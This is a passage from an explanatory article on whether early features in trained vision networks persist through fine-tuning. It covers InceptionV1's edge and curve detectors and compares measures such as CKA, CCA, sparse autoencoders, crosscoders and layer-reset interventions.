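# Do early features in trained vision networks persist through fine-tuning and further training?

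## What are early features, and what would it mean for them to persist?

A vision network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce a prediction, most often a label such as "beagle". Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little on a large set of example images. A feature is any property of the image that the network represents, in one unit or a combination of units. Early features are the ones represented in the early layers, which are closest to the image. In networks trained on natural photographs, they tend to be the same few: edges, colour contrasts, textures and, slightly further in, curves.

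Engineers seldom train a vision network from scratch for each new task. They take one already trained on a large, general collection of photographs and train it further on the images they care about, such as X-rays or satellite pictures. Whether the edge and curve detectors persist through that further training matters to anyone who wants to reuse them, or who has worked out how the old network functions and hopes the explanation still applies to the new one. The answer depends a good deal on what "persist" means.

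### From pixels to activations

A convolutional network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and processes it with filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is an activation. The network repeats this across the image to produce a map of activations, which are high wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A unit (or neuron) is one filter with its map, and a layer is a set of a few dozen or a few hundred units. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps instead of to pixels.

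A much-studied example is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described this 22-layer network, which set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 64 filters, each with 147 weights (7 by 7 pixels in three colours). The filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), turning a 224-pixel-wide image into 64 maps, each 112 positions wide. The paper contrasts the network with an older model of the visual cortex whose builders fixed its first filters in advance. Those were Gabor filters, which are striped, localised patterns that respond to edges of one orientation and width. In InceptionV1, training set all of the weights, including those in the first layer, and further training can change any of them.

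A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it at one position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width by starting from 1 and adding, for each layer up to the unit's own, the filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. In InceptionV1, the width is 7 pixels at the first layer, 11 at the second, and 19 at the third. From the fourth layer on, each layer runs filters of several sizes in parallel, and the widest branches of the fourth and fifth layers reach 59 and 91 pixels. With only 7 pixels, a first-layer unit can detect little more than an edge.

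In the vision transformer design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested at large scale, the network instead starts by cutting the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide. It writes each patch out as a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce the patch embedding, which has one vector per patch, or 196 for a 224-pixel image. Each column of the matrix acts as a filter applied once to each patch, without overlap, so the patch embedding is the closest thing a transformer has to a first convolutional layer. The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector. A series of blocks mixes information between patches through self-attention, in which each patch's vector takes in a weighted sum of vectors from all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain.

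A vision transformer's early layers are not limited to a small receptive field. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathered information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image while others attended only to nearby regions. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models that put a convolutional network before the transformer. They took this as a hint that local attention serves the same function as early convolutional layers. The principal components of the patch-embedding filters also looked like plausible building blocks for representing fine detail within a patch. Both observations are suggestive, but neither comes from testing individual features.

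### What the early layers of InceptionV1 contain

For InceptionV1 such tests exist. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out a programme, the Circuits project, for explaining the network unit by unit, and the group went on to sort all 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. (The total is the sum of the layer widths: 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480.)

The first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour changes to a roughly complementary one. The Gabor filters tend to come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so one responds to an edge running from dark to light and the other to an edge running from light to dark. InceptionV1's versions are messier than those of later networks, possibly because little of the training signal reached the first layer.

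In the second layer, many units combine several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a pair, to form complex Gabor units. These respond to an edge at a given angle and largely ignore its exact position and which side is darker, much like the "complex cells" that neuroscientists have found in the visual cortex. About a quarter of the third layer's units respond more strongly to a single long line than to a striped pattern. That layer also has many texture detectors and the first detectors for tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer adds detectors for proper curves, small circles, and fine texture beside a smooth surface, which can help find the outline of an object in front of a blurred background. The fifth layer has boundary detectors that combine several such cues, along with detectors for spirals, parting fur and even crude heads. It also still has plain colour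 units, and whether to call the whole layer "early" is a matter of taste.

The researchers defined the families themselves and regarded some as little more than a convenience. They studied a few units for months and many others for a few minutes.

### The curve detector

Researchers spent months studying some units, including the curve detectors in the fifth layer. Olah and colleagues chose these because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edges, and features that many researchers doubt, such as ears or cars. Each of the ten detectors is tuned to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. A full circle of that radius would be about 120 pixels across, wider than the unit's 91-pixel receptive field, so the unit responds to an arc.

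The group gave seven arguments that such a unit detects curves and not something that tends to accompany them. Four of these concern what makes the unit respond. When the group adjusted an image pixel by pixel to maximize the unit's activation, curves appeared. The ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most contained curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately contained flatter or slightly misaligned ones. Artificial drawings of curves also activated it, while straight lines and sharp corners produced no strong response. When the group gradually rotated a picture that activated one unit, that unit's activation fell as the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

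The other three arguments are about wiring. First, the weights into a curve detector from the smaller curve detectors below it are arranged in an arc, positive where the small curve runs along the large one and negative where it bends the opposite way. Second, the units in the layer above that use curve detectors include detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect. Third, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand and found that its curve units approximated the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. None of this evidence rules out a rare second stimulus that also activates the unit, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged, but few features in any network have passed as many checks.

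Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units, so a feature can be a single unit or be spread over several. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One deeper in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The ten curve units also leave gaps between their orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched the same layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and found further curve detectors, each spread over a number of units, that fill several of the gaps. One "double curve" unit, which responds to curves at two very different angles, split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, plus a remnant that shrank as Gorton made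 the autoencoder use fewer features at a time. Gorton presents these as examples from an early study, without a systematic count. They still show that someone who follows only single units through further training could miss a curve detector that was there all along, or report the loss of one that had moved to other units.

### Training, and training again

Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For every weight w, the computer calculates the gradient g, the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose, and then moves w a small step in the opposite direction, to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated many thousands of times on fresh batches of images. The gradient for an early layer is calculated back through every layer above it, and Szegedy and colleagues were concerned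 enough about its strength in a 22-layer network that they attached extra classifiers to intermediate layers.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from weights that are already useful. The new task usually has its own labels, so the last layer must be replaced. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced it with a layer whose weights all started at zero, then trained the whole network for as few as 500 steps on small datasets of pets and flowers and for 20,000 steps on ImageNet. The first step changes only the new layer, because the gradient to the layers below is multiplied by those zeros. After that, every layer can change.

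An engineer can also freeze some layers, holding their weights constant while the rest train. In the extreme case, only the new last layer learns, and the layers below it produce the same features for a given image throughout training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a version of this as a faster substitute for full fine-tuning when they had many models to compare.

Layer-wise learning-rate decay limits how much early layers change without freezing them. It multiplies the learning rate by a constant factor for each layer down from the top, so earlier layers take smaller steps. With a factor of 0.75 and twelve blocks, the patch embedding's learning rate is about 3 per cent of the last block's. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If the new task doesn't use a weight, no gradient counteracts this shrinkage. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of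 0.1, such a weight loses a ten-thousandth of its value per step and about 63 per cent over 10,000 steps. Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied weight decay in the first round of training, at strengths from 0.03 to 0.3, and switched it off for fine-tuning. Two studies that both report "fine-tuning" may therefore have treated the early layers quite differently.

### Four senses of persistence

Suppose a network with good curve detectors has gone through such further training. "The curve detectors persisted" could mean that the filters hold the same numbers as before (same weights). It could mean that each unit still responds to the same images to the same degree (same response). More loosely, it could mean that one can still recover the presence and angle of a curve from the layer's activations, in whatever combination of units (same information). Or it could mean that the layers above still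 use the curve signal to produce their output (same use).

A feature's response can easily change while its weights stay the same. A curve detector in the fifth layer depends on the four layers below it, so if an engineer freezes the fifth layer and trains the others, the detector may respond differently to the same image. Even if none of the network's weights change, the response can still change if another part of the model does. Gorton found that a port of InceptionV1 to another software library had slightly altered a normalisation step, which has no learned weights, and that this significantly changed the model's behaviour.

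Training can change how a layer's units respond to a feature, and whether the next layer can use that feature, without removing any information about it. Suppose a layer has two units, one whose activation h measures horizontal edges and one whose activation v measures vertical edges, and ignore the step that sets negative values to zero. Further training rotates the pair by 45 degrees, so the units now carry (h + v)/√2 and (v − h)/√2. The weights have changed, and neither unit responds as it did. No information is lost, because subtracting the new second activation from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly h. Whether the next layer can still use the feature depends on its readout, the weights it uses to extract the feature. If it still treats the first unit as a horizontal-edge detector, an image with one vertical edge of strength 1 and no horizontal edge gives a reading of 0.71 instead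 of 0. If the readout has rotated along with the units, the next layer works as well as before.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a study of networks that learn one task after another, explains forgetting in terms of this kind of change. Further training can rotate a feature's direction, as in the example, or scale it up or down. A feature becomes harder to read when its direction overlaps with those of other features, and scaling it down then makes it harder still. A feature can also keep its full share of the layer's capacity and still be lost to the network's output, because the readout no longer aligns with its direction. Retraining the layers above may be enough to fix a misaligned readout, but a feature that has faded and overlaps with others needs repair in the early layer itself.

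A network can also stop using a feature that otherwise persists. If we freeze all of InceptionV1 and train a new last layer to sort plain colour swatches, the curve detectors keep their weights and responses, but the output may hardly depend on them.

The first four of the seven arguments for the curve detector test whether a unit still responds the same way, and the arguments about wiring concern its weights and how the network uses it. None of these tests would detect a curve signal that had spread across other units with its information intact. Detecting it would require methods that compare whole layers or search them for directions that carry the signal.

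The question is therefore which of the four senses of persistence holds after a given kind of further training, and for how many of the early features. If an engineer froze the early layers, their weights are the same by construction, so the question is open only where training could change them. If the weights barely changed, the old features may have suited the new task, or the training may have been too weak or too short to move them. A similar-sounding claim about people is that early vision is fixed and unaffected by what the viewer knows and wants. Whether that claim carries over to networks, whose early weights are all learned and can change unless someone freezes them, depends on the same evidence.

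## How is the persistence of a feature measured?

Every measure of persistence compares two checkpoints, copies of the network saved before and after the further training. Some measures compare the weights directly. Most run the same images through both copies and compare the activations, either unit by unit or across a whole layer. A few alter the network and measure how its accuracy changes. The choice of measure matters because the same change to a layer can score 1 on one measure and 0.7 on another.

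### Weights and single units

Let w be the vector of a filter's weights before further training and w′ the vector afterwards. The relative distance, ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖, is the size of the change as a fraction of the filter's original length. The cosine, w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖), measures how similar the two patterns of weights are, regardless of length. It is 1 for filters that differ only in length and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

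Relative distance and cosine can lead to different conclusions. If weight decay alone shrinks a filter by 63 per cent, the relative distance is 0.63 but the cosine is still 1. The filter still detects the same edges, but more weakly, and a normalisation step after it may cancel that difference. A cosine should also be compared with the value expected by chance. For two random lists of 147 numbers, the size of a first-layer filter in InceptionV1, the cosine is typically within about 0.08 of zero. Real filters are smoother than random lists, so their chance similarities are higher.

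Distance and cosine similarity show only whether a unit's weights have changed. In the first layer, that nearly determines whether its response has changed too, because the pixels of a given image stay the same. In any later layer, a unit's inputs come from layers that may have changed, so its response has to be measured separately.

Researchers usually run the same images through both checkpoints, record the unit's activation at the same positions, and calculate the correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line. A unit can respond twice as strongly as before and still have a correlation of 1, so a study concerned with the strength of the response should also report the slope. The correlation also depends on the images used, so a high correlation on chest X-rays is weak evidence about how the unit now responds to photographs of dogs.

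Comparing units with the same index makes sense within one training run, but not between networks that started from different random weights, because the same feature may be in different units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that paired units across networks to maximize the sum of their correlations. Applying this method to one network before and after fine-tuning would find a curve detector that had moved to another unit, but not one that had spread across ten units.

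A cruder test of response ranks a set of images by how strongly they activate a unit at each of two checkpoints, then counts how many images are in the top 100 both times. With 50,000 images, two random lists of 100 would share 0.2 images on average, so an overlap of 40 is far above chance even though most of the list has changed. Small changes to an edge detector can produce a low overlap, because thousands of photographs activate it almost equally and are easily reordered. The overlap can also be high when the unit's weaker responses have shifted to something else. Gorton warned against judging a feature by its top images alone, and instead sampled images from ten equal bands between zero and the feature's highest activation. A comparison of checkpoints could use the same bands.

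### Canonical correlation analysis

Finding a signal that has spread over several units requires comparing whole layers. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two tables of a layer's activations, X from before the further training and Y from after it, each with one row per image and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, CCA finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the images. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until the narrower table has no dimensions left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

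CCA tests whether a layer holds the same information before and after further training, at least the information that a weighted sum can extract. If further training mixes the units in a way that a matrix can reverse, every correlation stays at 1. Kornblith and colleagues explain why one might want this. The next layer can absorb the reverse mixing into its own weights, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

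This tolerance causes two problems. The first arises when a layer has at least as many columns as there are images. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with CCA's tolerance then gives the same score whatever the layer contains. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 maps, which together hold about 800,000 activations per image. If each image is one row, each activation is a column, so the comparison would need more than about 800,000 images. Researchers can avoid this by giving each position its own row, which leaves 64 columns.

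The other drawback of CCA is that a direction with a millionth of a layer's variance counts as much as the strongest one, so noise can dominate the average. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) addresses this by first finding each layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance they carry. It then runs CCA on only the top components that together account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent. A variant, projection-weighted CCA, keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that contribute more to the layer's activations.

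Linear regression is simpler and in some ways measures persistence more directly. It is used to predict the old activations from the new ones, and the score is the share of the variance explained. For a single feature, the equivalent is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations fitted to predict, say, the angle of a curve. If a new probe fitted after fine-tuning works as well as one fitted before, the layer still contains the information. Applying the old probe to the new activations instead tests whether an unchanged readout would still work.

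### Linear CKA

Most recent comparisons of layers use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to this field in its linear form:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here YᵀX is the table of covariances between the new units and the old ones, up to a constant that cancels out. XᵀX and YᵀY are the corresponding tables within each layer. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can also get the same number by measuring the similarity of every pair of images in each layer, using the dot product of their activations, and then comparing the two lists of similarities. CKA is therefore a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two layers arrange the images.

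Linear CKA stays at 1 if a layer's activations are all rotated together or multiplied by the same constant. Unlike CCA, it falls if some directions grow relative to others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because training depends on scale (gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first) and because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. The drawback is that CKA gives very little weight to anything a layer represents weakly, as the second example below shows.

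In the earlier example, further training rotates two edge units, h and v, by 45 degrees, to (h + v)/√2 and (v − h)/√2. Suppose h and v are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The four entries of YᵀX are then each ±n/√2, where n is the number of images, and their squares add up to 2n². In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are each √2 n, so their product is also 2n², and CKA is exactly 1. Yet each unit has a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with its original response. A readout that still uses the first unit as h has a mean squared error of 2 − √2, or about 59 per cent of the variance of h.

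CKA would also be 1 if the two variances were unequal, but the units' correlations with their original activations could differ far more. If h had a variance of 100 and v had a variance of 1, the correlation would be 0.995 for the first unit but only 0.10 for the second, because h would account for most of the second unit's variance.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1, and further training deletes the weaker one. Up to the constant, ‖YᵀX‖² is 100², ‖XᵀX‖ is √(100² + 1²) and ‖YᵀY‖ is 100. CKA is therefore 100/√10,001, or about 0.99995, even though one of the two features is gone. With variances of 4 and 1, CKA would be 4/√17, or about 0.97. If a layer had 64 equally strong, uncorrelated features and lost one, CKA would be √(63/64), or about 0.992. A first layer could therefore lose all the information from one filter and still have a score that most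 readers would take for near-perfect persistence.

The other measures give these results:

| Measure | Two equal features, rotated by 45 degrees | Variances of 100 and 1, weaker feature deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each unit with its former self | 0.71 for both | 1 for the stronger; undefined for the weaker, which no longer varies |
| Average CCA correlation | 1 | 0.5 over the two original dimensions; 1 over the one that remains |
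| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 1 |
| Share of old variance that the new layer predicts | 1 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Error of an unchanged readout, as a share of the feature's variance | 0.59 for both | 0 for the stronger, 1 for the weaker |

SVCCA still gives a perfect score when the weaker feature is deleted. The stronger feature alone carries 99.01 per cent of the original variance, which is enough to meet SVCCA's threshold, so SVCCA drops the weaker one before making the comparison. Only a test of the weaker feature itself, such as a probe or a readout, measures the full loss.

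### High scores, low scores and what the network can do

Researchers have seen something similar to the deletion example in trained networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments that removed a layer's low-variance components. CKA hardly changed, even when the removal made linear probes significantly less accurate.

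CKA can also fall when nothing useful has been lost. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical study of when networks must come to resemble one another, gives a case where linear CKA equals 2M/(M² + 1), which tends to zero as M grows. The same formula gives the CKA between a layer before and after training if the layer has two uncorrelated features whose variances change from M and 1 to 1 and M. When M is 100, CKA is 0.02, although the next layer could recover both features exactly by rescaling its weights. *Contravariance Theory* concludes that a small error on its weaker test of alignment does not guarantee any minimum CKA.

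A few unusual images can have the same effect. Davari and colleagues copied a network's activations and moved those of some images in a direction that the next layer could ignore. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy falls towards a limit that depends mainly on the fraction of images left in place or, when only one image moves, on the number of images. They tried this on the last hidden layer of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they moved a whole class, CKA fell quickly to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

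Davari and colleagues then continued training the network to keep its outputs the same while changing its CKA scores. Making all its layers look alike, or all look different, lowered accuracy by no more than half a percentage point from 85.9 per cent. They could also make a chart of the scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree. Ordinary fine-tuning does not aim for particular CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues recommended using CKA together with other measures. Their result matters most for low scores, because a drop in CKA after fine-tuning could come from a few images whose features now lie far from the rest. A researcher can check for this by removing those images and calculating the score again.

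Shkolnikov (2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of CKA with performance, using eight image encoders, all vision transformers that differed in training method or size. He fitted linear probes to predict finger joint angles from each encoder's activations on photographs of hands. Across the 28 pairs of encoders, CKA had no detectable relationship with the difference in probe accuracy (rank correlation 0.03, p = 0.88). The encoders SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.41, yet the shares of variance that their probes explained differed by just 0.008. That difference was larger for DINOv2 and DINOv3, at 0.033, even though their CKA was 0.88.

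This is good evidence that two layers can support the same task without arranging images in the same way. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because Shkolnikov compared different models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, and took activations from whichever layer worked best, usually well past the early ones. The probes also only had to predict five numbers from about a thousand activations, and he notes that many different arrangements could support that. CKA scores and probe results might agree more closely within a single training run. Still, a CKA score can't replace a probe if the question is whether a particular feature is still available.

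### What to compare a score with

A CKA of 0.93 between a network's first layer before and after fine-tuning would be evidence of persistence only if the score would have been lower without it. Researchers use two controls to estimate that baseline.

One control is a second network trained on the same data from a different "seed", meaning different random initial weights. It never contained the original filters, so any resemblance comes from both networks having learned similar features. If the fine-tuned layer is no more similar to the original layer than to the same layer of the second network, training may have replaced the old features with similar ones. A much closer match to the original layer suggests that the features themselves persisted.

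To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, using different seeds. For every layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression, and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent with the versions of CCA and SVCCA, which is around or below chance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that CKA also matched corresponding layers across five ResNet-18 networks.

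This explains much of CKA's popularity, but the test has limits. Kornblith and colleagues found that every measure did reasonably well on Transformer networks, whose layers all have equal width. Matching layers by depth is also a much coarser task than establishing that their features are intact. And comparing a network with its own earlier checkpoint is easier than comparing networks trained from different seeds, so CCA's failure across seeds doesn't show that it fails within one training run.

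The other control is to train the same architecture from random weights on the new task and compare each layer before and after training. The random layers had no learned features to preserve, so any remaining similarity must come from the architecture, the images and the weights' random starting point. If this network's first layer scores 0.91, a score of 0.93 for the fine-tuned network's first layer is poor evidence that learned features persisted.

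This baseline seems to vary. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Using a different design, Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise the same photographs with random labels, and an untrained one. The early layers had relatively high CKA scores, but their filters looked drastically different, and linear probes confirmed that they weren't equally useful.

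A likely reason is that broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance in photographs. Even random filters pass on some of that variance, and CKA weights high-variance directions most heavily. This problem would affect early layers most, because they are closest to the pixels. For a study that reports high CKA in early layers, the most important comparison is therefore with an untrained network of the same architecture on the same images.

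### Sparse autoencoders

CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it can't show whether the curve detectors in particular survived. For that, one can break the layer's activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder and follow each of them. In the basic form that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe, an activation vector x passes through two steps:

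f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec, the decoder, is that feature's direction in the layer. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|, the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total activation. This "L1 penalty" pushes most activations to zero on any given input. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

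Gorton used autoencoders to find curve detectors that inspecting single units had missed. She trained them on the first five layers of InceptionV1, using activations sampled from ImageNet photographs, with two to eight times as many features as units. To test for curves, she followed the Circuits group's method of drawing curves of many orientations and radii and recording how many standard deviations above normal each feature responded. She found features that filled gaps between the known curve units, and others that closely matched those units.

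The gains extended beyond curves. One second-layer unit that the Circuits group could not classify contributed to separate features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. A fifth-layer unit that responded to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. If fine-tuning on pictures of cars removed the fur detector and kept the general one, the unit's response would change, and a unit-by-unit comparison might count the general detector as damaged.

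To measure persistence this way, one trains an autoencoder on each checkpoint and pairs features across the two. One can pair them by the cosine between their decoder directions, which tests whether a feature still points the same way in the layer, or by the correlation of their activations, which tests whether some feature still responds to the same images, whichever way it points. In the rotation example, successful autoencoders would recover h and v at both checkpoints. Each feature's activations would correlate perfectly across the checkpoints, but its two decoder directions would have a cosine of only 0.71.

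An autoencoder doesn't always find the same features twice, because its training begins with random weights and several dictionaries may reconstruct the activations about equally well. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, a study of how language models develop during training, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) argue that separately learned dictionaries can't be compared directly to measure persistence. A minimum precaution is to train two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint. If only 70 per cent of their features match, then a 70 per cent match between checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning isn't evidence that features were lost.

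The autoencoder's settings also matter. Raising the L1 penalty shifted the balance between the features that Gorton found in the "double curve" unit. If one checkpoint's dictionary had a single boundary feature and the next had separate features for fur boundaries and for all other boundaries, automatic matching could report one lost feature and two new ones even though the network had changed little or not at all.

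The features in a dictionary also depend on which part of the network it is trained on. In the fourth and fifth layers, Gorton first trained only on one group of filters (a branch), expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. When she later trained on the whole fifth layer, no feature lay entirely within the branch she had chosen. The most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and curve detectors ranked among the most concentrated. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over more than one layer. If further training moved a feature to another branch or layer, a dictionary trained only on the original location could therefore miss it, and the feature would seem to have been lost.

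In vision transformers, the early layers may be even harder to examine this way. Olson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each of DINOv2's 40 layers and found little feature activation in the earlier ones. But they used the class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image from block to block, so it probably holds little in the first few. The vectors for individual patches seem better for finding edges and textures.

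### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both checkpoints. It takes the old activations x₁ and the new activations x₂ for the same input, combines them into a single list of feature activations f, and reconstructs each set with its own decoder. Feature i therefore has one activation fᵢ but two directions, d₁ in the old layer and d₂ in the new. In the version Bayazit and colleagues used, training minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors and a penalty of fᵢ(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖) for each feature.

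The usual measure of persistence is the relative decoder norm:

‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0 means the feature contributes only to the old model's activations, a value near 1 only to the new model's, and a value near 0.5 to both. Some papers put the old model in the numerator, which reverses the scale. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, values near 1 indicate features specific to the old model.

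A relative decoder norm of 0.5 means that the feature is present in both layers at similar strength, but not that it kept its direction. In the rotation example, each feature would score 0.5, but the cosine between d₁ and d₂ would be 0.71 and an unchanged readout would fail. The relative norm and the cosine together distinguish a shared feature that kept its direction from one that changed direction.

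The penalty can make shared features look as if they belong to only one model. If a feature is active at strength f in both networks, with decoder lengths a and b, the penalty is f(a + b) for a single shared entry and fa + fb for two entries, one for each model. These penalties are equal and the reconstruction is equally good, so the crosscoder may learn two separate entries, making it look as if a new feature replaced the old one. The penalty can also shrink a weak decoder direction towards zero even though the feature is still present in that model.

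Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, and Kassem and colleagues both cite evidence of such errors and use BatchTopK instead. This method replaces the penalty with a limit on the average number of active features, so a duplicate takes a place that another feature could have used.

Kassem and colleagues found that this leads to the opposite error when fine-tuning changes only a few things. Rare, small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited capacity for common shared features and omits the changes. They tested a modified crosscoder on language models fine-tuned to acquire a narrow new behaviour, such as a false belief. It recovered features that controlled those behaviours, while standard versions did not find features with comparable effects. A standard crosscoder could therefore show nearly complete persistence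 in early vision even if fine-tuning had altered a few filters in ways that matter for a few images.

Because a crosscoder uses the same list of feature activations for both networks, it also can't show directly whether one of them now responds differently. Yu and colleagues had this problem when comparing a small language model before and after it learned from a teacher model. The decoder norms were almost identical at both checkpoints. The natural remedy, feeding the crosscoder only one checkpoint's activations, was unreliable because the two sets of activations differed so little. Training the crosscoder had determined only the sum of their encoder weights, leaving the difference between them close to its random starting values.

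They solved this by placing the same checkpoint's activations in both inputs, so that the random difference cancelled out. More than 98 per cent of the commonly active features then fired at rates within 20 per cent of the original, but a few had changed more, including a feature for the word "Wait" that fired 35 per cent less often in one of their models. Researchers have also used crosscoders to follow features in vision networks that learn tasks in sequence, but these tests of the method's errors all come from language models, so it is still unclear how large the errors are in early vision layers.

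### Interventions

Finding out whether a network still uses a feature requires intervening on it. The most familiar intervention, freezing the early layers during fine-tuning, tests whether the old features are good enough for the new task. They are if the network does as well with those layers frozen as with them trainable. But the features might still have changed if the layers had been trainable, so layer-freezing results are not evidence about persistence itself.

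Resetting a layer tests whether a fine-tuned network can still use its old early features. After ordinary fine-tuning, researchers restore one early layer's weights from before fine-tuning, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure accuracy. If accuracy holds, the later layers can still work with the old features. Swapping follows the same procedure but uses a layer from another network, such as one trained from a different seed.

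If accuracy collapses, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the edge units have rotated by 45 degrees and the readout has rotated with them, so the fine-tuned network works perfectly. To find horizontal edges, the new readout subtracts the second unit from the first and divides by √2. With the old units put back, it computes (h − v)/√2, so a vertical edge of strength 1 produces a reading of −0.71 instead of 0. The network fails although both checkpoints contain the same information, because neighbouring layers have come to depend on each other's current form, which is called co-adaptation. Briefly retraining only the later layers after the reset can distinguish co-adaptation from a case where the old features are no longer adequate. If accuracy recovers, the old features were still adequate and only the readout had moved.

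A finer intervention targets one feature. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much less strongly a language model would prefer a correct answer to a wrong one if they set one crosscoder feature to zero. They made this estimate for each checkpoint and divided one checkpoint's effect by the sum of both, as with the relative decoder norm. The result always depends on the task used. The equivalent test in a vision network would be to remove a curve feature before and after fine-tuning and compare how far the preference for "beagle" over "basset" falls.

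Such tests are necessary because the amount of change in a layer is a poor guide to its importance. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, and separately estimated which components the models relied on for each task. The layers that changed most generally did not hold the most important components. To check those estimates, they replaced the important components' signals with signals from a corrupted input, and performance fell much further than when they did the same to an equal number of random connections. If vision networks behave similarly, the size of a shift in an early layer may not show how much it matters for accuracy.

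## When do early features form and settle during a network's first training?

How early layers develop during a network's first training bears on what happens to them during fine-tuning. If a network's edge detectors form in the first few epochs (passes through the training images) and then stay the same while the layers above them keep changing, they have already persisted through a good deal of further training. Since 2013, studies of convolutional networks have mostly reported this pattern. In August 2026, a study of a vision transformer reported nearly the opposite, though it defined settling differently.

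### From the bottom up

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tracked how features changed as an eight-layer convolutional network trained for 70 epochs on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For a random selection of units in each layer, they found the training image that activated each unit most, set every other activation in the layer to zero, and ran the remaining signal backwards through the network to the pixels. The resulting picture showed which parts of the image had activated the unit. They did this after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs. The pictures for the lower layers stopped changing within a few epochs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 epochs to develop.

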